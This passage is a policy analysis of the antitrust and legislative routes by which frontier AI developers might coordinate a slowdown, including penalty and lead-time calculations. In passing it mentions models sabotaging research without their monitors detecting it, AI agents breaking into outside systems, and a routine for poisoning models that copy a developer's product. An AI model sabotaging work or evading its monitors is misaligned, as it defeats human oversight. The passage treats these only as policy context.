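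The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies reached this agreement mostly on September 12, through Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies. The plaintiffs object to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Pacing means almost exactly this, so its supporters can't easily deny that it would restrain competition, though they can deny that they have agreed to do it.

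The plaintiffs allege that they are harmed because subscriptions are worth less if models improve more slowly. According to Stan, they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could kill everyone if self-serving private agreements control its safety. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

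Harm may be the weakest part of their case. To win damages, subscribers would have to show that the agreement had already deprived them of something, such as a better model that it delayed. This would have been hard to show six days after the essay, and Google and OpenAI have released several new models since. An injunction is easier to seek in this respect, because the plaintiffs only need to show a threat of future harm.

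*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no court had certified the class by October 3, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December. The defendants' first good chance to end the case is a motion to dismiss. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft used one in September to defeat an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users over its cloud contract with OpenAI, though the judge refused to send the users' remaining claims to private arbitration.

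### What counts as proof of an agreement

To survive a motion to dismiss, the *Buist* plaintiffs have to satisfy *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). In that case, customers of regional telephone companies alleged that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that such a complaint needs enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior alone doesn't do this. Each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. The customers also cited a chief executive's public remark that entering a rival's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court did not think this made a conspiracy plausible.

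Companies in a concentrated market may lawfully watch and respond to one another, even if they all end up charging more. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement therefore need "plus factors", facts that are hard to explain unless the companies coordinated.

A ruling from the same district court gives examples of these. On November 14, Judge Noël Wise let a suit against the memory chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron continue, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). The buyers alleged that the companies had restricted the supply of ordinary memory chips while prices rose 697% in 18 months. Wise thought it significant that all three had failed to expand production despite record prices and had adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers in the same month. She did not count the companies'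 public statements to investors in the buyers' favor. She also declined to rely on meetings at industry conferences, because an earlier appeals court decision gives them almost no weight unless plaintiffs identify what the companies exchanged there.

The *Buist* plaintiffs have less of this kind of evidence. Their case would be stronger if several developers had adopted the same 14-day wait in the same week, with the same unusual exceptions, while losing customers. Only Anthropic is known to have adopted such a wait, and it did so more than two months after the plaintiffs sued. OpenAI's pauses in the autumn followed its own safety incidents, which gave it an obvious reason to pause without consulting anyone.

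But the plaintiffs argue that the companies made their deal openly, so they aren't asking the court to infer a secret one from similar behavior. Stan quotes their claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The Sherman Act doesn't require a conspiracy to be secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and proposed restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement without proof that the distributors had discussed it with one another. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and then took part.

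Amodei's essay resembles that letter in calling publicly for named competitors to act together, but the distributors put specific restrictions into effect, while the replies to Amodei were much vaguer. Musk's "Dario is right" can mean that he agreed with an opinion without promising to act. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, which suggests that there was no finished agreement. None of the executives named a growth rate, a date or a model that he would delay.

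What happened in the days after the essay helps the plaintiffs more. Two days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. It could equally mean that they were discussing tests and evaluators, which Altman seemed to mean by "the work of providing this confidence".

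The July employee statement adds little, because competitors are generally free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

On the public record, the essay and the same-day endorsements are probably too vague to prove an agreement alone. The private talks might make one plausible, at least between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not mention it. If the suit survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and meeting records, which would show whether anyone discussed release dates or research budgets. A single email in which one company promised to delay a model if a rival did the same would be stronger evidence than all the public statements.

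### The law applied to three designs

Developers could try to slow down by agreeing on a growth rate, sharing a safety test, or each acting alone. The ratings in this table are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these approaches for AI.

| Design | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment in the US | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute may grow threefold a year | Yes, on how fast to develop | High risk of the per se rule | Restrictive by nature; needs the exemption |
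| Models take a shared safety test | Yes, on the test | Probably the rule of reason | Often lawful; a strict release rule may need the exemption |
| Each developer sets its own limit | No | Lawful | Lawful |

Agreeing on a shared growth rate carries the most legal risk. Suppose three developers that would each have expanded their training compute fivefold next year agree to stop at threefold. Although compute is an input, limiting it would restrict output, just as an agreement not to build factories would. A common rate also preserves the leader's advantage, so a court could easily conclude that the agreement is a deal to protect market shares, whether or not it is.

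The companies could improve their chances by limiting only research and leaving each developer free to set its own prices and serve as many customers as it liked. They could also make the limit part of a real joint safety project and end it when the project finished. Even then, a careful lawyer would probably advise against signing without government protection.

A shared safety test is easier to defend because it needn't set anyone's pace. Suppose an outside group requires monitors to catch 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage before a developer releases a model. If one company passes in March and another in July, the second company's customers wait longer, but nobody agreed on a date, and a company that solves the problem quickly gains an advantage. Customers can't easily tell whether a model would sabotage their work, so a reliable test also gives them information that helps them choose,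 which is the kind of benefit to competition that courts recognize under the rule of reason.

A test can still disguise an agreement to restrict competition. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Court recognized that private standards can help competition, but only if the process keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. An AI test should therefore come from people who don't work for the leading developers, be open to newcomers, and have a threshold based on evidence. If internal messages showed that executives had chosen 99% because they expected nobody to reach it for a year, their test would look much like an agreement to delay.

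An agreement not to release any model that fails a safety test carries more antitrust risk than an agreement to publish the results and let each developer decide, but it also does more to slow a careless company. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also thought a standard-setting organization might work under existing law. They are probably right about tests, but a test does little to limit the pace of development if each company can still release whatever it likes.

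Section 1 covers agreements, so a developer that slows down by itself is safe under it. Anthropic can keep its 14-day wait, and OpenAI can decide to match it after reading about it. Legal risk arises when one company makes its restraint depend on another's. If Anthropic said "we will wait 90 days if OpenAI does too," it would be inviting a deal, and if OpenAI then announced a 90-day wait, plaintiffs could argue that it had accepted. Even without such an announcement, the Federal Trade Commission might object to the invitation, since it has used a separate law against executives who publicly invited rivals to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a maker of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how prices could rise if a rival cooperated.

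## Making the agreement lawful and giving someone power to enforce it

American courts would probably refuse to enforce a pace agreement if one developer broke it and its rivals sued for breach of contract. In 1909 the Supreme Court refused to make a customer pay a wallpaper cartel for goods the customer had already received, because collecting the debt would have meant enforcing the cartel's agreement. Developers that sued over an unlawful slowdown would also be giving prosecutors proof that they had agreed to one.

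Developers can avoid this problem by making no promises to one another. Anthropic's 14-day wait is lawful because the company adopted it alone, but that also means Anthropic can drop it at any time. A company that abandoned a limit while still advertising it might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but it could avoid that by announcing the change. An enforceable slowdown needs both legal permission and someone who can punish violations, and most legal routes provide only the permission.

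### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme in which, if one model fails a safety test, every developer pauses work on similar models. Felstead later analyzed the scheme under antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make a developer pause. The antitrust column follows Felstead's analysis.

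| Version | Why a developer would pause | What a breach could cost | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Reputation | Low |
| Mutual agreement | A promise to its rivals | Damages, if a court would enforce the promise | High |
| Common auditor | A contract with the auditor | Damages, with the same doubt | Lower, but still serious |
| Legal duty | A statute | Fines or other legal penalties | Very low |

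Under the scheme, after one company's model failed, its rivals would pause their own work, restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, even though they had done nothing wrong. Public pressure seems unlikely to make a company withdraw a profitable product because of a rival's test result. Alaga and Schuett also leave open what counts as failing and how similar two models have to be, so a reluctant company could argue that its own model was different.

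Voluntary steps can be substantial. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers it uses to screen for misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But Anthropic can reverse these measures, perhaps just when a rival pulls ahead.

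A mutual agreement or a common auditor adds a commitment, and Alaga and Schuett suggest giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings, which would help it discover a breach. It could impose fines only if the contract provided for them and a court was willing to enforce them. Only a legal duty would both make the coordination lawful and penalize developers who breach it.

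### What existing law can protect

Developers that want to make an agreement lawful have five main options. Three exist already, and the other two need new legislation.

| Route | Who has to act | Rough time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Weeks to months | Reassurance about a federal suit |
| Cooperative research statute | The companies, by filing a notice | Up to 90 days after signing | Rule of reason; no triple damages |
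| Defense Production Act agreement | The president or a delegate, and the attorney general | About five months in 2020 | A defense to federal and state antitrust claims |
| New exemption | Congress and the president | Ten weeks in one case, often years | Whatever Congress writes |
| Law that sets the pace | Congress and the president, or a state | Often years, plus time to write rules | No agreement needed |

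To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. It can change its mind later, but according to its rules, it has never brought criminal charges after giving a favorable answer to companies that had disclosed everything. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer some requests within seven days.

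A letter doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. In the earlier example, subscribers who lost $240 million could still sue for $720 million, although the executives would have much less reason to fear prison. The department would be more likely to approve a shared safety test than a growth limit. If it refused, the developers would be worse off than if they had never asked, because their request would show that they knew about the legal risk.

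General guidance would help more companies. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead says several commenters have asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers. He wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Courts often consider such guidelines but don't have to follow them.

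The cooperative research statute is the 1984 law that gave SEMATECH its limited immunity. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture don't need permission to go ahead. If someone sues, the court must apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $240 million in the same example.

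Five developers could use this statute to build a shared laboratory that develops monitors for sabotage, the kind of safety work a slowdown is supposed to make time for. But the statute generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect the venture's secrets. The statute would almost certainly not protect a clause limiting each member's own capabilities R&D to 15% of its compute.

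The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the strongest existing protection against antitrust suits. If conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, the president or a delegated official can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors. The attorney general has to consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement then have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency received this authority in late March and had an agreement on medical supplies in force by mid-August.

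The government has mostly used these agreements to increase the supply of things like masks and shipping capacity. A court might doubt that slower AI development helps national defense. The government could reasonably reply that the act treats the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defense, and that AI agents have already broken into outside companies' systems. The larger obstacle is that the president has to want the agreement. Because the agreement is voluntary, a developer that decided to race could also leave it.

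### A new exemption or a direct limit

Congress can pass antitrust exemptions quickly. In July 1961 a federal judge blocked the National Football League from selling its teams' television rights as a package, and President Kennedy signed an exemption about ten weeks later. An exemption for AI developers would be far more controversial, and Felstead opposes a general one. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

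A narrow exemption might cover only listed limits on capabilities R&D, require a government official at every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after two years. Because the agreement would be lawful, its members could sue one another for breaking it. They could also deter cheating with deposits. For example, five developers might each deposit $5 billion, and any developer proven to have violated the agreement would forfeit its own deposit. American courts usually refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for it, so Congress would have to authorize the deposits explicitly.

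If a law set the pace directly, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. For example, if Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, each company would obey separately, including those that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution because following a legal mandate "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors", though in June he considered it the least likely in the near term.

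A state could act without waiting for Congress. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited growers' raisin sales, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't restrain the states themselves. California could therefore order a slowdown, or approve one that developers had designed, without breaking antitrust law. To approve a developers' plan, it would have to clearly adopt the limit as state policy and actively supervise it.

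### Amodei's request and the government's response

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging" and would require government support. The waiver he wanted could be an exemption or a Defense Production Act agreement. A business review letter would be much weaker than a waiver.

The administration has shown little enthusiasm for binding limits. Sacks had already rejected an antitrust waiver, and on September 29 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes that day's accord to mean that the United States will keep its self-regulatory approach.

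The administration has created a body that could support a stronger arrangement. On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The attorney general would have to consult the FTC chairman about a Defense Production Act agreement. The task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

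Meeting with the task force doesn't give developers immunity. In the 1930s, oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to raise its price argued that federal officials had known about their program. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that the companies would not have gained immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program or tacitly approved it. Developers that agreed on a growth rate in front of the FTC's chairman would still need one of the formal protections.

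### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump signed the accord with executives of five AI developers and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

1. *Internal controls* monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
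2. *An internal team* checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator* makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies use a similar structure. It helps when a company has sensible rules that its staff might ignore, but much less when the rules are too weak, because the auditor mainly checks whether the controls work as intended.

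The September text had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

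The roadmap for safety controls resembles half of the chip industry's roadmap, since it would show when safety tools should be ready but not when more capable models will need them. A company could increase its effective compute 50-fold in a year and still meet every deadline. A later version could require a particular control before a developer passed a particular level of capability.

Because the accord has no penalties, officials could do little to a company that hired no auditor by December 31 except criticize it or informally favor its competitors for government work. A company that hired an auditor on time but gave that auditor three years to report would still have kept its promise, since, as Stan notes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation adds little if a company thinks it would lose the race by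 complying.

The accord could still make later rules easier to write. The companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu, whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. They disagree mainly about whether anything compulsory should follow.

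### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's answer in November was an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Parekh explains that companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would then test it for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.

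The most important part is the power to block training runs as well as releases. With capability thresholds, this power would be "close to a license to train", as Parekh puts it, because an agency could stop a model too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

This goes further than his company's position five months earlier. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, suggested ways for an agency to fine developers, stop them from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Those remedies do not include blocking training, which limits their use for pacing. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can sabotage research without its monitors detecting it. A ban on deployment would keep the model from customers, but the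 developer could still use it internally to help build its successor. An agency with the power to block training could also stop the developer from training that successor.

The June framework is more specific about who would have to comply. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks, publish risk reports every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An agency would therefore receive evidence regularly before it had to decide whether to intervene.

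OpenAI's essay of the same day proposed limits but no one to enforce them. A company worried about its rivals has more reason to trust Amodei's approach, because a rival can't withdraw from a law when competition intensifies. But Congress would have to pass that law, while OpenAI's approach needs only agreement among the companies.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI, according to Parekh. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports growing calls for new restrictions. A bill would still need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes,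 so it would require many Republican votes.

Some Republicans might join them. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop companies from deploying certain advanced models unless they had taken part in a testing program at the Energy Department. It would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closer than the White House accord to giving the government power to order a slowdown, though it restricts deployment more than research. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose would go much further and is correspondingly less likely to pass. Bills that haven't passed by early January expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

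Requirements for testing, audits and incident reports have the best chance of becoming law, partly because the companies have already accepted weaker versions. A power to block training seems unlikely to become law while Trump opposes new AI rules, unless a serious incident changes his mind. The accord's reference to future laws would then let him support such a power without disowning his earlier policy.

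The other difficulty is time. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition. Suppose Congress passed a law in June 2027 and an agency needed another year to write its rules. At the 15-fold yearly growth in the earlier example, effective compute would increase about 58-fold between December 2026 and June 2028 (15 to the power of 1.5). Congress could save time by writing simple requirements into the law itself. A 60-day waiting period could take effect almost immediately, whereas an agency would need time to set a capability threshold and learn how to measure it.

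States may act sooner than the federal government. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Many companies would prefer one national rule to 50 state ones. Anthropic would accept a national rule that displaced state laws on frontier safety only if it were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures and displaced those laws only for the functions Congress had chosen to take over. Mowshowitz (2026), who otherwise criticizes Anthropic's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that states must stay free to regulate frontier AI. State laws are particularly useful for pacing because California can bind developers in its territory even if the federal government prefers self-regulation.

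### Objections to an agency with this power

Critics worry that regulation would entrench the leading companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer with $60 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend a tenth. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company if it spent less than $1 billion a year on research, but not a newcomer that had no revenue and spent $1.2 billion. Congress could reduce this burden by paying for evaluations from a common fund to which each company contributed in proportion to its revenue.

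A law also takes the decision away from the leading company. This only partly answers Karpf's objection to letting the industry regulate itself, because the companies know more about the technology than anyone else and will help write the rules. Lawmakers could require officials to disclose their meetings with developers, and could give the law an expiry date so that companies that benefit from it would have to defend it again.

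Congress could also write a bad measure of which models are at the frontier into law and then fail to change it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold seemed high enough to single out frontier models in 2025, but McCandlish's disclosure showed that it would have missed some of them a year later. Anthropic proposes that an agency review its criteria at least once a year and perhaps switch from training compute to capabilities.

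Giving an agency more freedom creates a legal problem, though. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. A law that told an agency to "manage frontier risk" might not let it block a $10 billion training run. Congress would do better to explicitly grant the power to block training and let the agency update the measurements that trigger it.

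Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. An administration could block a company it disliked and approve a friendlier competitor, or threaten to do so to extract favors. This worry is realistic in 2026 because Amodei himself is, in Basu's description, a "MAGA bogeyman", a favorite target of Trump's supporters. Even people who trust the present government with this power have to consider that the next one would inherit it.

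Anthropic suggests several safeguards. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing any remedy, apply the same standards to equally capable models, and act only on listed violations rather than on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. A 30-day order, for instance, would pause the training run while judges examined the evidence.

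These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. One of the listed violations is an independent evaluator's finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, so an administration might try to influence the choice of evaluator. The framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, which would make this harder, but the same agency might produce the ratings. It would be safer to have the evaluators rated by a separate body whose members serve fixed terms.

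### Penalties that outweigh the gain

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost exceeds what the company gains by cheating. If the gain is G and the chance of getting caught is p, the fine F has to satisfy

F ≥ G / p.

Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that broke a limit, released its next model six weeks early and earned an extra $500 million a week would gain $3 billion. The table compares this gain with penalties for a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue. The first three penalties come from existing laws or the 2025 bill, which don't limit pace but show the scale of fines lawmakers have considered.

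| Penalty | Amount | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day for six weeks (the minimum in the 2025 Senate bill) | $42 million | Cannot deter |
| 3% of worldwide revenue (EU AI Act) | $1.8 billion | Cannot deter |
| 10% of worldwide revenue | $6 billion | 50% |
| 12-week ban on selling the new model | $6 billion | 50% |

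Fixed fines would do little to deter companies of this size. Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with global revenue and rise with repeated violations, but doesn't give a percentage. If audits caught 64% of violations, the fine in this example would have to be about $4.7 billion, or 7.8% of revenue. Better inspection allows lower fines, which also do less harm when inspectors make a mistake.

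Unlike a fine that costs the company as much, a sales ban takes back the time the company gained. But it also punishes customers, and the company could keep using the model internally. Banning the company from using the model for AI research would remove more of the advantage that matters in a close race. The agency could also reduce the company's allowance for research compute for the following year, provided it could check the company's chips.

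Lawsuits after an accident are another possible penalty. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the new law, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but can't ensure safety alone. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the company was worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. Plaintiffs also have to wait until the harm has happened, so lawsuits can't help if a disaster destroys the courts.

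Prison sentences are harder than fines to treat as a business expense. Under present law, an executive could go to prison for joining a slowdown but not for breaking one. A pacing law could reverse this by making it a crime to hide a training run or knowingly certify a false compute report. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which would protect an executive who made an honest mistake about how to classify a project.

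Even severe fines won't deter a company that thinks a violation could win the whole race. Suppose cheating raises its chance of gaining a $1 trillion market by five percentage points. The expected gain is $50 billion, so with a 64% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be at least $78 billion, more than the company's yearly revenue. An agency would do better to stop a training run that breaks the agreement while it is under way. It would need inspectors who could find the run in time and an order that data center owners would obey.

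## Developers and countries that do not join

A government can stop a training run only if it has power over the developer or the data center. American law doesn't reach developers in China, and no government can recall a model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A voluntary agreement also doesn't cover new domestic companies, which could rent the chips that members stop using. If any of these outsiders overtakes members that have slowed down, it will then determine how fast the frontier advances.

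### How long a lead lasts

Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons, which are that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

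It is easy to calculate how long a lead lasts. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the usual rate. If the members slow to a fraction s of that rate and the outsider doesn't slow at all, the members lose 1 − s months of their lead every month. The lead is gone after

L / (1 − s) months.

If members have an 8-month lead and slow to half speed (s = 0.5), the outsider catches up after 16 months. Cutting their growth in effective compute from tenfold to threefold a year has nearly the same effect, since ln 3 / ln 10 is 0.48.

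Members with an 8-month lead can delay their progress by a total of 8 months before outsiders catch up, whatever speed they choose. If they stop completely, the lead lasts 8 months. At half speed it lasts 16 months, during which they make 8 months of progress and end up 8 months behind where they would have been. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the same delay over a longer period, which may suit safety researchers who need new models to study.

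The American lead over Chinese developers is probably a little shorter than 8 months. Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese frontier AI was generally considered to be about seven months behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Leading American companies also have unreleased models better than the ones they sell, so the true lead may be longer than it looks from outside. Even so, a lead of this size can't by itself provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability.

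Milder rules barely reduce American developers' lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this argument about laws such as California's SB 53, which mostly require disclosure. If such a law slowed American developers by 1%, an 8-month lead would last 800 months, or about 67 years. The risk that China will win is therefore a serious objection to pacing but a weak one to most of the safety rules that legislators have passed.

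Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never specifies which kind of lead he means. A country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in factories, and higher benchmark scores don't give it the capacity to build drones. The choice of lead also affects how long members could slow down. If American developers were 8 months ahead in general ability but only 3 months ahead in hacking, moving at half speed would use up the hacking lead in 6 months. Members would have to decide which leads they need to keep.

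### Outsiders who learn from the leaders

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed, which Lifland and colleagues dispute. Chinese companies distill American models (train their own models on the American models' outputs) and can also steal models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less worth distilling or stealing.

Suppose a fraction c of an outsider's progress comes from the members' work, and that this part slows down as much as the members do. The outsider's rate falls from 1 to (1 − c) + cs, and the lead lasts

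L / [(1 − s)(1 − c)] months.

This table again uses a lead of 8 months and members at half speed.

| Share of outsider's progress that depends on members | Outsider's rate | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 0.88 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 0.63 | 64 months | 32 months |
| All | 0.50 | Indefinitely | No limit |

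If half of Chinese progress depends on American work, the members can slow down by twice their lead, which would give Amodei his extra year. Nobody knows the real share. *America First*, a newsletter essay on whether the US could pace AI alone, suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models, and describes its own argument as speculative.

There is some evidence that a substantial share of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American models. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product, which Anthropic probably wouldn't have written if it thought copying didn't matter. But Chinese developers also make much of their progress independently. *America First* credits them with several techniques now central to American models, and the Carnegie Endowment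 calls Chinese researchers very inventive, even with much less computing power.

The table is probably too optimistic about the first months of a slowdown, because a developer that is behind can keep learning from members' released models. It is too pessimistic about the last months, because an outsider that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. An outsider could also speed up independently. If AI took over enough Chinese research to raise the outsider's rate to 1.5 while members stayed at 0.5, it would close the 8-month lead in 8 months, and the members would have gained only 4 months of delay.

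Members could make copying harder by keeping their best models private for longer. This would protect their lead, but customers would wait longer for those models and outsiders would see less of what the members were building.

### Open weights and rented chips

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. A sales ban can do little about copies already on people's own machines, and anyone who downloads the model can use it for research or remove its safeguards.

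Open weights could also undermine a waiting period such as the nine months that Lifland and colleagues propose. If the best open-weight model were seven months behind the frontier, anyone outside the agreement could download a research assistant roughly two months ahead of the ones the members were allowed to use. The members would still have far more chips and better researchers, but a long wait would be hard to defend.

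A new company would need chips, and there are plenty that the leading developers don't use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts the world total at roughly the equivalent of 16 million H100 chips in operation, which leaves more than 8 million for everyone else. About 43,000 H100s, or half a percent of those 8 million, running at 30% of capacity could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Renting them would cost roughly $280 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

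Besides paying for the final training run, a new company would need experiments, data and people who know how to train such a model, although it could hire some of those people from members whose research had slowed. Most of the world's other chips are already used for work such as recommending videos. Epoch AI also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's compute. In its illustration, their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years.

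A badly designed limit would make it easier for developers outside the agreement to rent chips. If the five largest developers cut research from 64% of their compute to 19% and had no other use for the chips, they would free the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. Rental prices would fall, and outsiders could take over the research that members had given up. A research cap that lets members use the chips to serve customers largely avoids this. The other remedy is a rule that data center owners rent out large clusters for training only to customers who keep to the limit.

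### Export controls

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead as well as use it. His September essay asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers elsewhere, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the calculation, export controls lower the outsider's rate. If a chip shortage held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their usual speed, an 8-month lead would last 32 months with members at half speed.

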